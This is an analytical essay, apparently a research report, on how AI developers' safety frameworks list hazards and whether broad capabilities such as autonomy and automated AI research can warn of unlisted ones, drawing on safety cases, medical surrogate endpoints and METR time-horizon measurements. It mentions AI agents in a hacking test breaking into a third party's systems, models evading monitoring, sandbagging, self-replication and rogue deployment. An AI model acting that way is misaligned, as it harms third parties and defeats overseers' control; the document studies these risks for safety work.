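# Broad AI capabilities, such as autonomy and automated AI research, as stand-ins for hazards no one has listed

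## How AI developers list the hazards they track

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tracks in its models, and when and how it will act on them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google in May 2024. The policies began as voluntary, but GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes them as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

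Each framework contains a short list of categories. Some are named categories, defined by a particular harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, while others are broad categories, defined by an ability that could serve many ends. The broad categories include autonomy, the ability to pursue a long task through many steps without human help, and automated AI research, in which AI systems do or greatly speed up the work that produces better AI. Named categories don't cover a hazard (a way in which an AI system could contribute to severe harm) that nobody has listed. One argument for keeping the broad categories is that a model would presumably need a good deal of general ability to cause any unlisted danger, so tracking general ability should give some warning.

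### From category to response

The frameworks share several parts. A category is an area of concern, and a threat model describes step by step how an AI system would cause harm in that area. A threshold is the level of capability, or sometimes of use, at which the developer acts. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and the response is what the developer has committed to do if it has.

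OpenAI went through all of these with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. The category was cybersecurity, one of three that OpenAI tracks most closely under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy. In the threat model, a system that can break into any software would let a lone attacker hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. OpenAI sets two thresholds per category, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

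OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, a rating none of its earlier models had received.

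OpenAI's written policy is to halt further development after a Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Astra came to refuse 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release and planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

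These tests measured proxies, which stand in for something that cannot be measured directly, in this case a catastrophic cyberattack. OpenAI says that its automated evaluations measure proxies for a threshold, and that slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities, check whether the automated results hold up. OpenAI can do this check because it knows what the proxies stand in for. If nobody has described a hazard, there is nothing to check the results against.

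### The current lists

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four rows of thresholds. Two cover AI that helps with chemical and biological weapons, one for help to people with basic technical training and the other for help to well-funded teams trying to develop new weapons. The third covers misaligned AI systems (those that act on goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers AI that automates research and development in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, though for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

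Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, follows, lists four domains. OpenAI has three tracked categories and five "research categories", areas that it studies but does not yet hold to thresholds. In May 2026 it also published a separate policy for legal compliance, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, while stating that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

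| Policy | Named categories | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), tracked | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, version 2, research only | Nuclear and radiological | Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation; sandbagging (performing differently under test); undermining safeguards |
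| OpenAI, legal compliance (May 2026) | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation | Machine-learning research and misalignment |

Sorting these hazards into named and broad is partly a matter of judgment. Cybersecurity counts as named because a cyberattack is a particular harm, but OpenAI also worries that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could evade its monitoring and so compromise its ability to track every other risk. Anthropic's row on misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets, and that have moderate autonomy and a capacity for subterfuge. The row is broad because the harm it describes is sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe,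 and Anthropic does not specify what the catastrophe would be. The loss-of-control levels in OpenAI's compliance policy are also broad. The highest level describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods.

Only two subjects appear in all three companies' main lists: biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. OpenAI and Google also list cyberattacks. Anthropic gives them no separate entry, and writes that it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. Cyberattacks are the same hazard for all three companies, so the differences must come from how each company draws up its list.

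The developers come closest to discussing dangers beyond their own lists in their entries on automated AI research. Anthropic warns that such automation could make all the threats in its table "(and more)" develop very quickly. OpenAI expects new capabilities and risks to emerge faster than its oversight can identify them. Google expects whoever controls a model that can automate AI research to quickly gain abilities far beyond those described in Google's other thresholds.

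Google's method shows the limit of a list for hazards that are not on it. Google analyses "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. It deems a model that reaches none of its thresholds acceptable to develop and deploy, because the model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to those scenarios. If the tests are good, this inference holds for the paths Google foresaw, but it gives no assurance about others. Google therefore commits to keep looking for further risk domains.

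OpenAI's list may soon change. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. It was still working on a framework to codify its new safeguards for training when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September.

### What the lists leave out

A hazard can be missing from a framework because the developer deliberately excluded it, because the developer overlooked it, or because nobody has thought of it yet.

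OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks did not fit its criteria. It still forbids political manipulation with its products and investigates influence operations, but outside the framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that society has to do part of the work but found the argument unconvincing. He pointed to the top level of the old category, which covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own natural interest. His objection seems right for that level. OpenAI's reasoning suits a model that writes decent opinion pieces much better than one that OpenAI had earlier called a potential weapon for controlling nation-states. A year later OpenAI listed manipulation in its compliance policy, though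 still not in the framework. It calls its approach there exploratory and sets no graded levels for manipulation.

Overlooked hazards are harder to document, since companies seldom record what they failed to think of. A partial example is what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. In retrospective testing, OpenAI found that the safeguards on its released products, which had not been applied in this setting, would probably have prevented the break-in. The example is only partial because cybersecurity was on the list, and the framework mentions models that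 bypass sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. People missed a way that a listed hazard could arise, which was that a test of a dangerous ability could itself do the damage.

No one can give an example of a hazard that nobody has thought of yet, because describing it requires thinking of it. Once someone has described it, a developer can choose whether to list it. For the same reason, no one can count such hazards or estimate how severe they would be. OpenAI could restore persuasion to its list by amending a document, and a more thorough search might have found the danger in the hacking test, but neither remedy would cover a hazard that no one can yet describe.

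### OpenAI's five criteria for admission

OpenAI has published an explicit rule for what gets onto its list. Under version 2, a capability becomes a tracked category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
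- Severe: there is a plausible threat model that ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could stop it from following.

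The last two criteria describe the harm itself, so a hazard could meet them without anyone knowing. (The fifth also excludes harms that build up slowly and that society could still repair, however large they grow.) Plausibility and measurability, as OpenAI defines them, depend on what assessors can do. Someone has to identify a pathway to the harm and build a test that tracks the harm. A hazard that nobody has named fails both criteria, however probable it is. Severity depends partly on the assessors too. An unnamed hazard may in fact be severe, but the criterion as worded requires a threat model, which someone must first think of.

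The rule is strict for a good reason. A threshold that no test can track will not reliably trigger anything, and OpenAI would spread its effort too thin if it listed every vague worry. However, the rule favors hazards that people already understand.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". It does not specify what those consequences would be or whom they would hurt, so a category can apparently meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking even if the eventual harm is unspecified. OpenAI judged the threat models for long-range autonomy, and for a model's ability to replicate itself and survive on its own, too immature to meet the criteria, and made these research categories instead.

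Self-improvement, the broad category that made OpenAI's list, has not been the first to reach its threshold. When OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it treated them all as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none was High in self-improvement.

### The 2023 search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had dealt with the problem more directly. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; and "model autonomy". It called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a continuing process to find "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified. OpenAI would regularly assess whether to add a category and how to grade it, follow outside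 research, and monitor misuse of its models.

A process like that is well suited to catching hazards a company has overlooked, once a researcher has described them or a user has begun to exploit them. If nobody has thought of a hazard, the first sign of it might be the harm it causes.

OpenAI tracked model autonomy partly because a model needs autonomy before it can copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself or acquire resources. It described its whole list as a minimal set of "tripwires", conditions that would have to be present before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Such a set could cover more than a list of dangers, since one ability may be necessary for many different disasters, including some that no one has described. But OpenAI chose the tripwires by working back from scenarios it could envision, so a scenario it could not envision might not trigger them.

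Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divided model autonomy into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents version 2 as a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most. The framework's main text has no separate process for unknown unknowns and instead provides for periodic review of the categories. For hazards that no one has yet described, Anthropic's and Google's policies also rely on further review and on one or two broad categories each.

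## Three ways a broad capability could stand in for unnamed hazards

The argument from necessity is that a catastrophe would require certain abilities, so a model without them could not cause one. OpenAI's 2023 tripwires depended on this argument. The argument from correlation is that dangerous abilities tend to rise together, so a measure of general ability gives some warning of all of them. The argument from acceleration is that some abilities, above all automated AI research, could make new hazards arrive faster than anyone can list them, which would give developers reason to act on those abilities directly.

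The three arguments often appear together, but the same test result means different things under each. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses all three in discussing six abilities that might call for costly protections. Holden Karnofsky wrote it as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

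### Necessity

The necessity argument is clearest in work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

An inability argument is a kind of safety case for AI which holds that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if nothing restrains it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes how a developer would make one. A red team, playing the part of attackers, lists ways that users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome. It then designs safe "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out those plans should also be able to do. For example, an AI system might survive on the internet by earning money and copying itself, so a proxy task could be to open an account on Mechanical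 Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The developer trains the system on demonstrations of the task and, if the system still fails, infers that it could not carry out the larger plan.

The developer also has to argue that this training would have brought out any hidden ability, and that the system will not gain the ability after release. Finally, the red team must be about as good at finding harmful plans as the users and AI systems it is guarding against.

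*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument in terms of "capability red lines" that a system must not cross, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes one for cyberattacks. Arguments of this kind start from harms that someone has described. Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors". One worry is that an AI system could devise a harmful plan that the red team had not considered, and they suggest that a developer could argue against this by testing how well the system plans. That step extends the inability argument to hazards that nobody has described. In general form, with A standing for a broad ability such as planning, it runs:

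1. Every severe harm in a certain class, including harms nobody has described, requires an AI system with ability A.
2. This model lacks A.
3. Therefore, this model cannot cause any harm in that class.

If both premises are true, a result below the threshold rules out the whole class at once. Anthropic plans to use similar reasoning for one of its broad categories, sabotage by misaligned AI, where it expects that its case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". A result above the threshold proves much less, because it shows that the model has one thing a harm would require, and the harm may require several others.

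The second premise can fail because testers underestimate a model. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Developers can allow for such surprises by leaving a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task, since a model that fails even those is probably far from being able to do the task itself. Karnofsky proposes that developers first describe a "limit eval", the hardest test of a dangerous ability that anyone could run in principle. They can then build easier-to-run tests of its prerequisites, and a model that fails those would very likely fail the limit eval.

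The first premise is much harder to defend. It is a claim about harms, many of which nobody has described, so no test of a model can confirm it. Shevlane and colleagues also note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. A model that loses track of a plan after an hour might still help with a project lasting months if a person did the long-range planning and gave the model the work in small pieces.

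A developer can make the premise more likely to be true by narrowing the class of harms. Almost by definition, any harm that an AI system carries out alone over several weeks requires autonomy, including harms nobody has described. However, this class leaves out every harm in which people do part of the work. If the class includes all severe harms, the premise is probably false for any single ability.

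The argument also becomes less useful as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think that tests of dangerous abilities can give strong evidence of safety, but rate such tests weak on scalability, meaning how well the approach applies to more powerful AI. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities that the argument requires it to lack. The necessity argument relies on AI having stable, well-understood limitations, and Karnofsky (2025) warns in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that it no longer does.

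### Correlation

A broad ability could be a useful warning sign even if no harm strictly requires it. It would be enough for dangerous abilities to come along with it:

1. So far, models with more general ability have also had more dangerous abilities.
2. The ability behind an unlisted hazard will follow the same pattern.
3. This model has less general ability than the models in which serious dangers have appeared.
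4. Therefore, this model probably lacks the ability behind an unlisted hazard.

Shevlane and colleagues mention the pattern while discussing a different problem, their worry that developers who share the results of danger tests will reveal to competitors how advanced their models are. They write that such results "will often correlate with the model's overall capabilities". One reason they give is that a more capable model can do more kinds of task and so has more ways to cause harm. Extreme harm is hard to bring about, and even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it.

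Karnofsky also expects AI to become able to automate AI research earlier than research in other fields, because AI companies are especially likely to train their models for it, experiments give quick feedback, and little of the work requires a physical presence. He therefore chose it to represent the other fields where automated research could be dangerous, including robotics and surveillance, though each might eventually deserve its own tripwire. He thinks this timing is a reason to prioritize tests of AI research even for someone who sees no danger in AI improving itself. Anthropic likewise tests only AI research among the fields in its research category, partly because it considers the field easier to assess and close to what AI systems are currently good at.

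On this argument, a score below the threshold makes unlisted dangers less likely but does not rule them out. A score above it makes them more likely without indicating which ones, so it is mainly a reason to search harder.

The argument is weakest where it extends the pattern to abilities nobody has tested. Researchers can find correlations only among abilities they measure, and they chose to measure the dangerous ones because someone had already thought of the danger. A hazard may have gone unnoticed because it depends on an unusual ability. Shevlane and colleagues point out that some abilities emerge only in larger models, while others get worse with scale before they get better.

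Specialized systems are a more obvious exception. Karnofsky's paper is mostly about large language models, but he notes that AI tools for biological design might need their own tripwires. Such a tool might do badly on a general benchmark because it cannot answer ordinary questions, yet still be dangerous when used by an expert. He also proposes a separate tripwire for finding and exploiting software flaws, since a model could far surpass human experts at that task without being a good all-round hacker.

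### Acceleration

The acceleration argument treats a broad ability as a cause of new hazards:

1. AI with ability A would greatly speed up AI progress.
2. Faster progress would produce new hazards faster.
3. People could not speed up the work of identifying hazards and preparing protections by as much.
4. Therefore, once a model has A, hazards will arrive before anyone has listed them, and developers should act on A itself.

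Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top AI research teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each. He argued that if a model could do their work, the effect could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. AI might then become far better than people at many tasks, including military research, "leading to a wide set of quickly emerging, difficult-to-predict risks". He suggested preparing for a wide variety of risks, including some that seem far-off, before a model reaches this level. He acknowledged that the most serious risks, such as AI systems with dangerous goals of their own, are speculative and highly debatable.

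The three developers' entries on automated AI research contain a shorter version of the same argument. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a related 2024 proposal by an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award. Their proposed red line would allow an AI system to improve itself or another AI only if people explicitly approved the change and helped make it. The rule would apply even if no one could say what harm the improvement would cause.

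If the premises hold, a result above the threshold justifies action even when nobody can say which hazards are coming. A result below it means only that AI is not yet speeding up progress in this way, and the model could already pose a hazard nobody has noticed. The reverse is true under the necessity argument, where results below the threshold are the ones that provide reassurance.

How far AI research ability speeds up progress is an empirical question. The claim that people could not keep up is the least supported premise, because the AI that speeds up research might also help to find hazards and build defenses. Karnofsky similarly suggests that if AI made fraud easier, early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, including AI detection, before the losses grew very large. But it helps banks respond quickly that they already know what fraud looks like. Some protections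 also take a long time to prepare even when the threat is clear, such as securing a model against theft by a state-backed group, which is one of Karnofsky's examples. Even if people cannot keep up, it is still an open question what a developer could usefully do about a hazard it cannot describe.

### The chance of missing a hazard

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a test for a broad ability, A, could miss. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of carrying a severe unlisted hazard. In 70% of the cases where the hazard is present, it depends on A. A test for A catches 90% of those cases and none of the others.

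The test then catches 63% of all cases (0.7 × 0.9) and misses 37%. The chance that the model has an unlisted hazard and the test misses it is 37% of 2%, or 0.74%. If only 30% of the cases run through A, the test catches just 27% of them, and the chance of a missed hazard is 1.46%. In general:

chance of a missed hazard = p × (1 − s × c)

Here p is the chance that the hazard is present, s is the share of that chance that runs through A, and c is the proportion of that share that the test catches. With p at 2%, the results are:

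| Share running through A | Missed, with a 90% test | Missed, with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 70% | 0.74% | 0.60% |
| 50% | 1.10% | 1.00% |
| 30% | 1.46% | 1.40% |
| 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

At a share of 30%, replacing the test with a perfect one lowers the chance of a missed hazard by only 0.06 percentage points. The share matters much more, but nobody knows what it is. Experts can trace the steps of a named hazard to see which require A, but they can't do this for a hazard no one has described. The 2% is also a guess. It affects the size of the risk, but not the proportion of the risk that the test removes, which depends only on the share and the quality of the test.

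Even if every unlisted hazard depends on A, the 90% test leaves a 0.2% chance of a missed hazard. For comparison, Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the chance that a developer's AI systems cause a catastrophe while in use. The two figures measure different things, because a model could have a hazard that never leads to a catastrophe.

In these terms, the necessity argument is that the share is close to 100% for some class of harms. The correlation argument is about hazards that do not depend on A. If the models that carry them usually have a lot of A anyway, the test may still give a warning. If it does so half the time and the share is 30%, the chance of a missed hazard falls from 1.46% to 0.76%.

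That apparently large improvement may only mean that many models test positive. Broad abilities are useful for ordinary work, so many harmless models will also cross the threshold. If half of them do, a positive result raises the chance that a model carries the hazard only from 2% to about 2.5%. The correlation is informative only if models with unlisted hazards cross the threshold more often than harmless ones do.

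The acceleration argument concerns the 2% itself, which would grow if AI research sped up and nobody identified new hazards any faster. Developers can try to reduce that 2% by looking for unlisted hazards before they release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that they commit to open-ended testing for this purpose, backed by a stated method, resources and expertise. It scored one developer's framework 0% on this point because the framework mentioned no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment. A developer without such a procedure depends more on its broad categories.

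### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem with proxies for decades. A trial that waits to see whether patients die can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for when this is legitimate. A test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. His main condition, in simplified notation, is:

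λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at time t, S is the history of the patient's surrogate measurements up to that time, and x is the treatment. The equation means that once researchers know the surrogate history, also knowing the treatment does not improve their prediction of the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. The equation does not hold if a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a dangerous side effect.

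A broad AI ability would meet this standard only if two models with the same score on it carried the same risk of severe harm, regardless of their training, tools and users. A single score is unlikely to account for all those differences. Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He considered a universal surrogate impractical, and a broad category meant to stand in for every unlisted hazard would have to be nearly universal.

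The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a proxy that misled. Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, and CAST tested whether suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The investigators recruited 2,309 survivors and first checked whether one of three drugs suppressed their extra beats. It did in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to receive the drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded by the proxy measure in everyone who entered the main trial.

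*Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, as summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The finding applies to people who have had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied it too broadly by extending it to other heart conditions.

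The extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain that a surrogate can predict the outcome for individual patients even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its effect on the outcome. In operable breast cancer, patients who have a complete response to drug treatment before surgery relapse or die at less than half the rate of other patients. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the rate of complete response explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

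The correlation argument for AI relies on evidence like that from individual patients. It shows that models with higher scores have had more dangerous abilities, but not what happens when a developer deliberately changes the score. Training a model to stay below a threshold might lower its score without removing the danger. Shevlane and colleagues warn that an evaluation can no longer indicate risk if researchers train models to pass it.

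Buyse and colleagues also discuss the proportion of a treatment's effect that runs through the surrogate, which resembles the 70% or 30% in the calculation above. For a perfect surrogate it is 100%. This proportion is hard to estimate even with detailed records of treatments and deaths, and the available methods rely on untestable assumptions. Even a well-supported surrogate can become less reliable. In ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that one reason for such declines is that patients can receive a growing number of active treatments after the surrogate is measured. They also warn that a surrogate validated on older drugs may not work for a drug with a new mechanism.

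The CAST investigators learned that their proxy had failed because they could count deaths. An AI developer that uses A as a warning sign of an unlisted hazard has no outcome to count, since nobody knows which events to record. Validating a surrogate also takes data from several trials, and nobody would accept several catastrophes to validate a capability test.

Medical researchers do not always check their proxies either. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, a review of 18 British appraisals of cancer treatments, ranks the evidence for surrogates from biological plausibility, the lowest level, through consistent association in observational studies, to evidence from randomized trials. Of the 37 surrogates in the review, 11 had support from randomized trials and seven had no evidence. Researchers could still collect evidence for those seven, but the case for using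 a broad proxy for an unlisted hazard cannot rise above plausibility until someone identifies the hazard.

Developers could partly make up for this by checking whether a broad measure would have warned of a currently listed hazard if nobody had listed it. For example, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk but not in self-improvement, so the self-improvement threshold alone would have given no warning of either danger. One family of models is weak evidence, and the method works only for hazards that people eventually named, which may be the easier ones to foresee.

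## Autonomy as a warning sign

Evaluators have tested AI models for autonomy, the ability to carry out a long task without human help, since early 2023. Autonomy has perhaps the most obvious link to harm of any broad capability, because an AI system would usually have to work unaided for some time to cause a disaster on its own.

Autonomy differs from general skill, which is how much a model knows and can work out. A model that answers a difficult chemistry question in a single reply shows skill but no autonomy. Autonomy also differs from agency, at least as engineers use the word. A developer makes a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, and letting it choose its next step, but the agent may still lose track of its task after ten minutes. Autonomous replication is narrower than autonomy. It is a model's ability to obtain money and computers, run copies of itself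 on those computers and keep the copies running without help. A model could write software alone for a week and still fail at this, for instance because it could not pass a bank's identity checks.

### From self-replication to long tasks

The earliest tests were for self-replication. In early 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. Later that year the team built four simple agents from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and gave them 12 tasks that a self-replicating system might face, such as setting up another language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team then became an independent organization called METR, which now produces much of the public evidence on autonomy.

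Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic also looked for early signs of self-replication. In October 2024 it adopted a different checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model that reached it was not necessarily dangerous, but Anthropic would then test it for more serious abilities. The new checkpoint was easier to measure, because grading software is much easier than staging an escape onto the internet, but it was also further removed from any particular harm.

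Google made autonomy one of the four domains in its first framework, in May 2024. The threshold, which was close to ARC Evals' original concern, was a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. In February 2025, Google replaced the domain with levels of "instrumental reasoning", which measure whether a model understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Google's current framework covers that danger under misalignment.

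In 2025, OpenAI found the threat models for long-range autonomy immature and made it only a research category. The company's definition suggests why. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out enough steps, without human direction, to cause a harm that OpenAI already rates High, such as a cyberattack. Autonomy defined this way makes a listed danger worse but does not point to any danger outside the list. To track autonomy separately, OpenAI would have had to describe what else a long series of actions might lead to.

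None of the three companies' main frameworks now has a threshold that a model can cross through autonomy alone. Anthropic's comes closest, since moderate autonomy is one of several conditions in its row on misaligned AI. METR has also widened its attention from models that escape onto the internet to agents working inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" risk, roughly the risk that such agents start operating outside their developer's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

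### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR assembles well over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade.
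2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary mean. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.
3. It gives the AI model tools and runs it six times on each task. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
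4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and one way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% for any β. For example, a model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and about 17% of 40-hour tasks. This model would fall below a threshold set at a 40-hour horizon, even though it would finish about one in six tasks of that length.

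The percentages do not mean that a model can keep trying until it succeeds. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help mainly with the mixed group.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not how long an AI system can act alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent might therefore finish a "40-hour" task within a day, which would leave people less than 40 hours to intervene.

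The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and criteria for success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. But agents can far exceed their usual horizon on some kinds of work. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents could already complete some of its tasks that would take people weeks. If an unlisted hazard depended on work of that kind, a warning based on a model's average horizon would come too late.

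METR's time horizon estimates have risen so quickly that its tests can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls that the longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the new estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, METR could give only a minimum of 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

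METR has since built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is not far above Cotra's January forecast, but because the tasks had changed, it does not show that she was right after all, and comparing it with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would not give a reliable growth rate.

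### How much warning a threshold gives

A developer could use time horizons to buy preparation time. Suppose it begins preparing when a model reaches 8 hours, the top of Anthropic's old checkpoint, and wants its protections ready by 40 hours, a working week. Both lines are only examples. If horizons grow at a steady rate, then:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(upper line / lower line)

Going from 8 to 40 hours takes log₂(5), or about 2.32 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 8.4 months. Several errors could change the answer:

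| Assumption | Warning before 40 hours |
|---|---|
| Horizons double every 3.6 months and the measurements are right | 8.4 months |
| The true doubling time is 10% shorter | 7.5 months |
| The true doubling time is 10% longer | 9.2 months |
| True horizons are 2.3 times the measured ones | 4.0 months |
| Measured horizons are 2.3 times the true ones | 12.7 months |
| The first model past 8 hours lands at 19 hours | 3.8 months |

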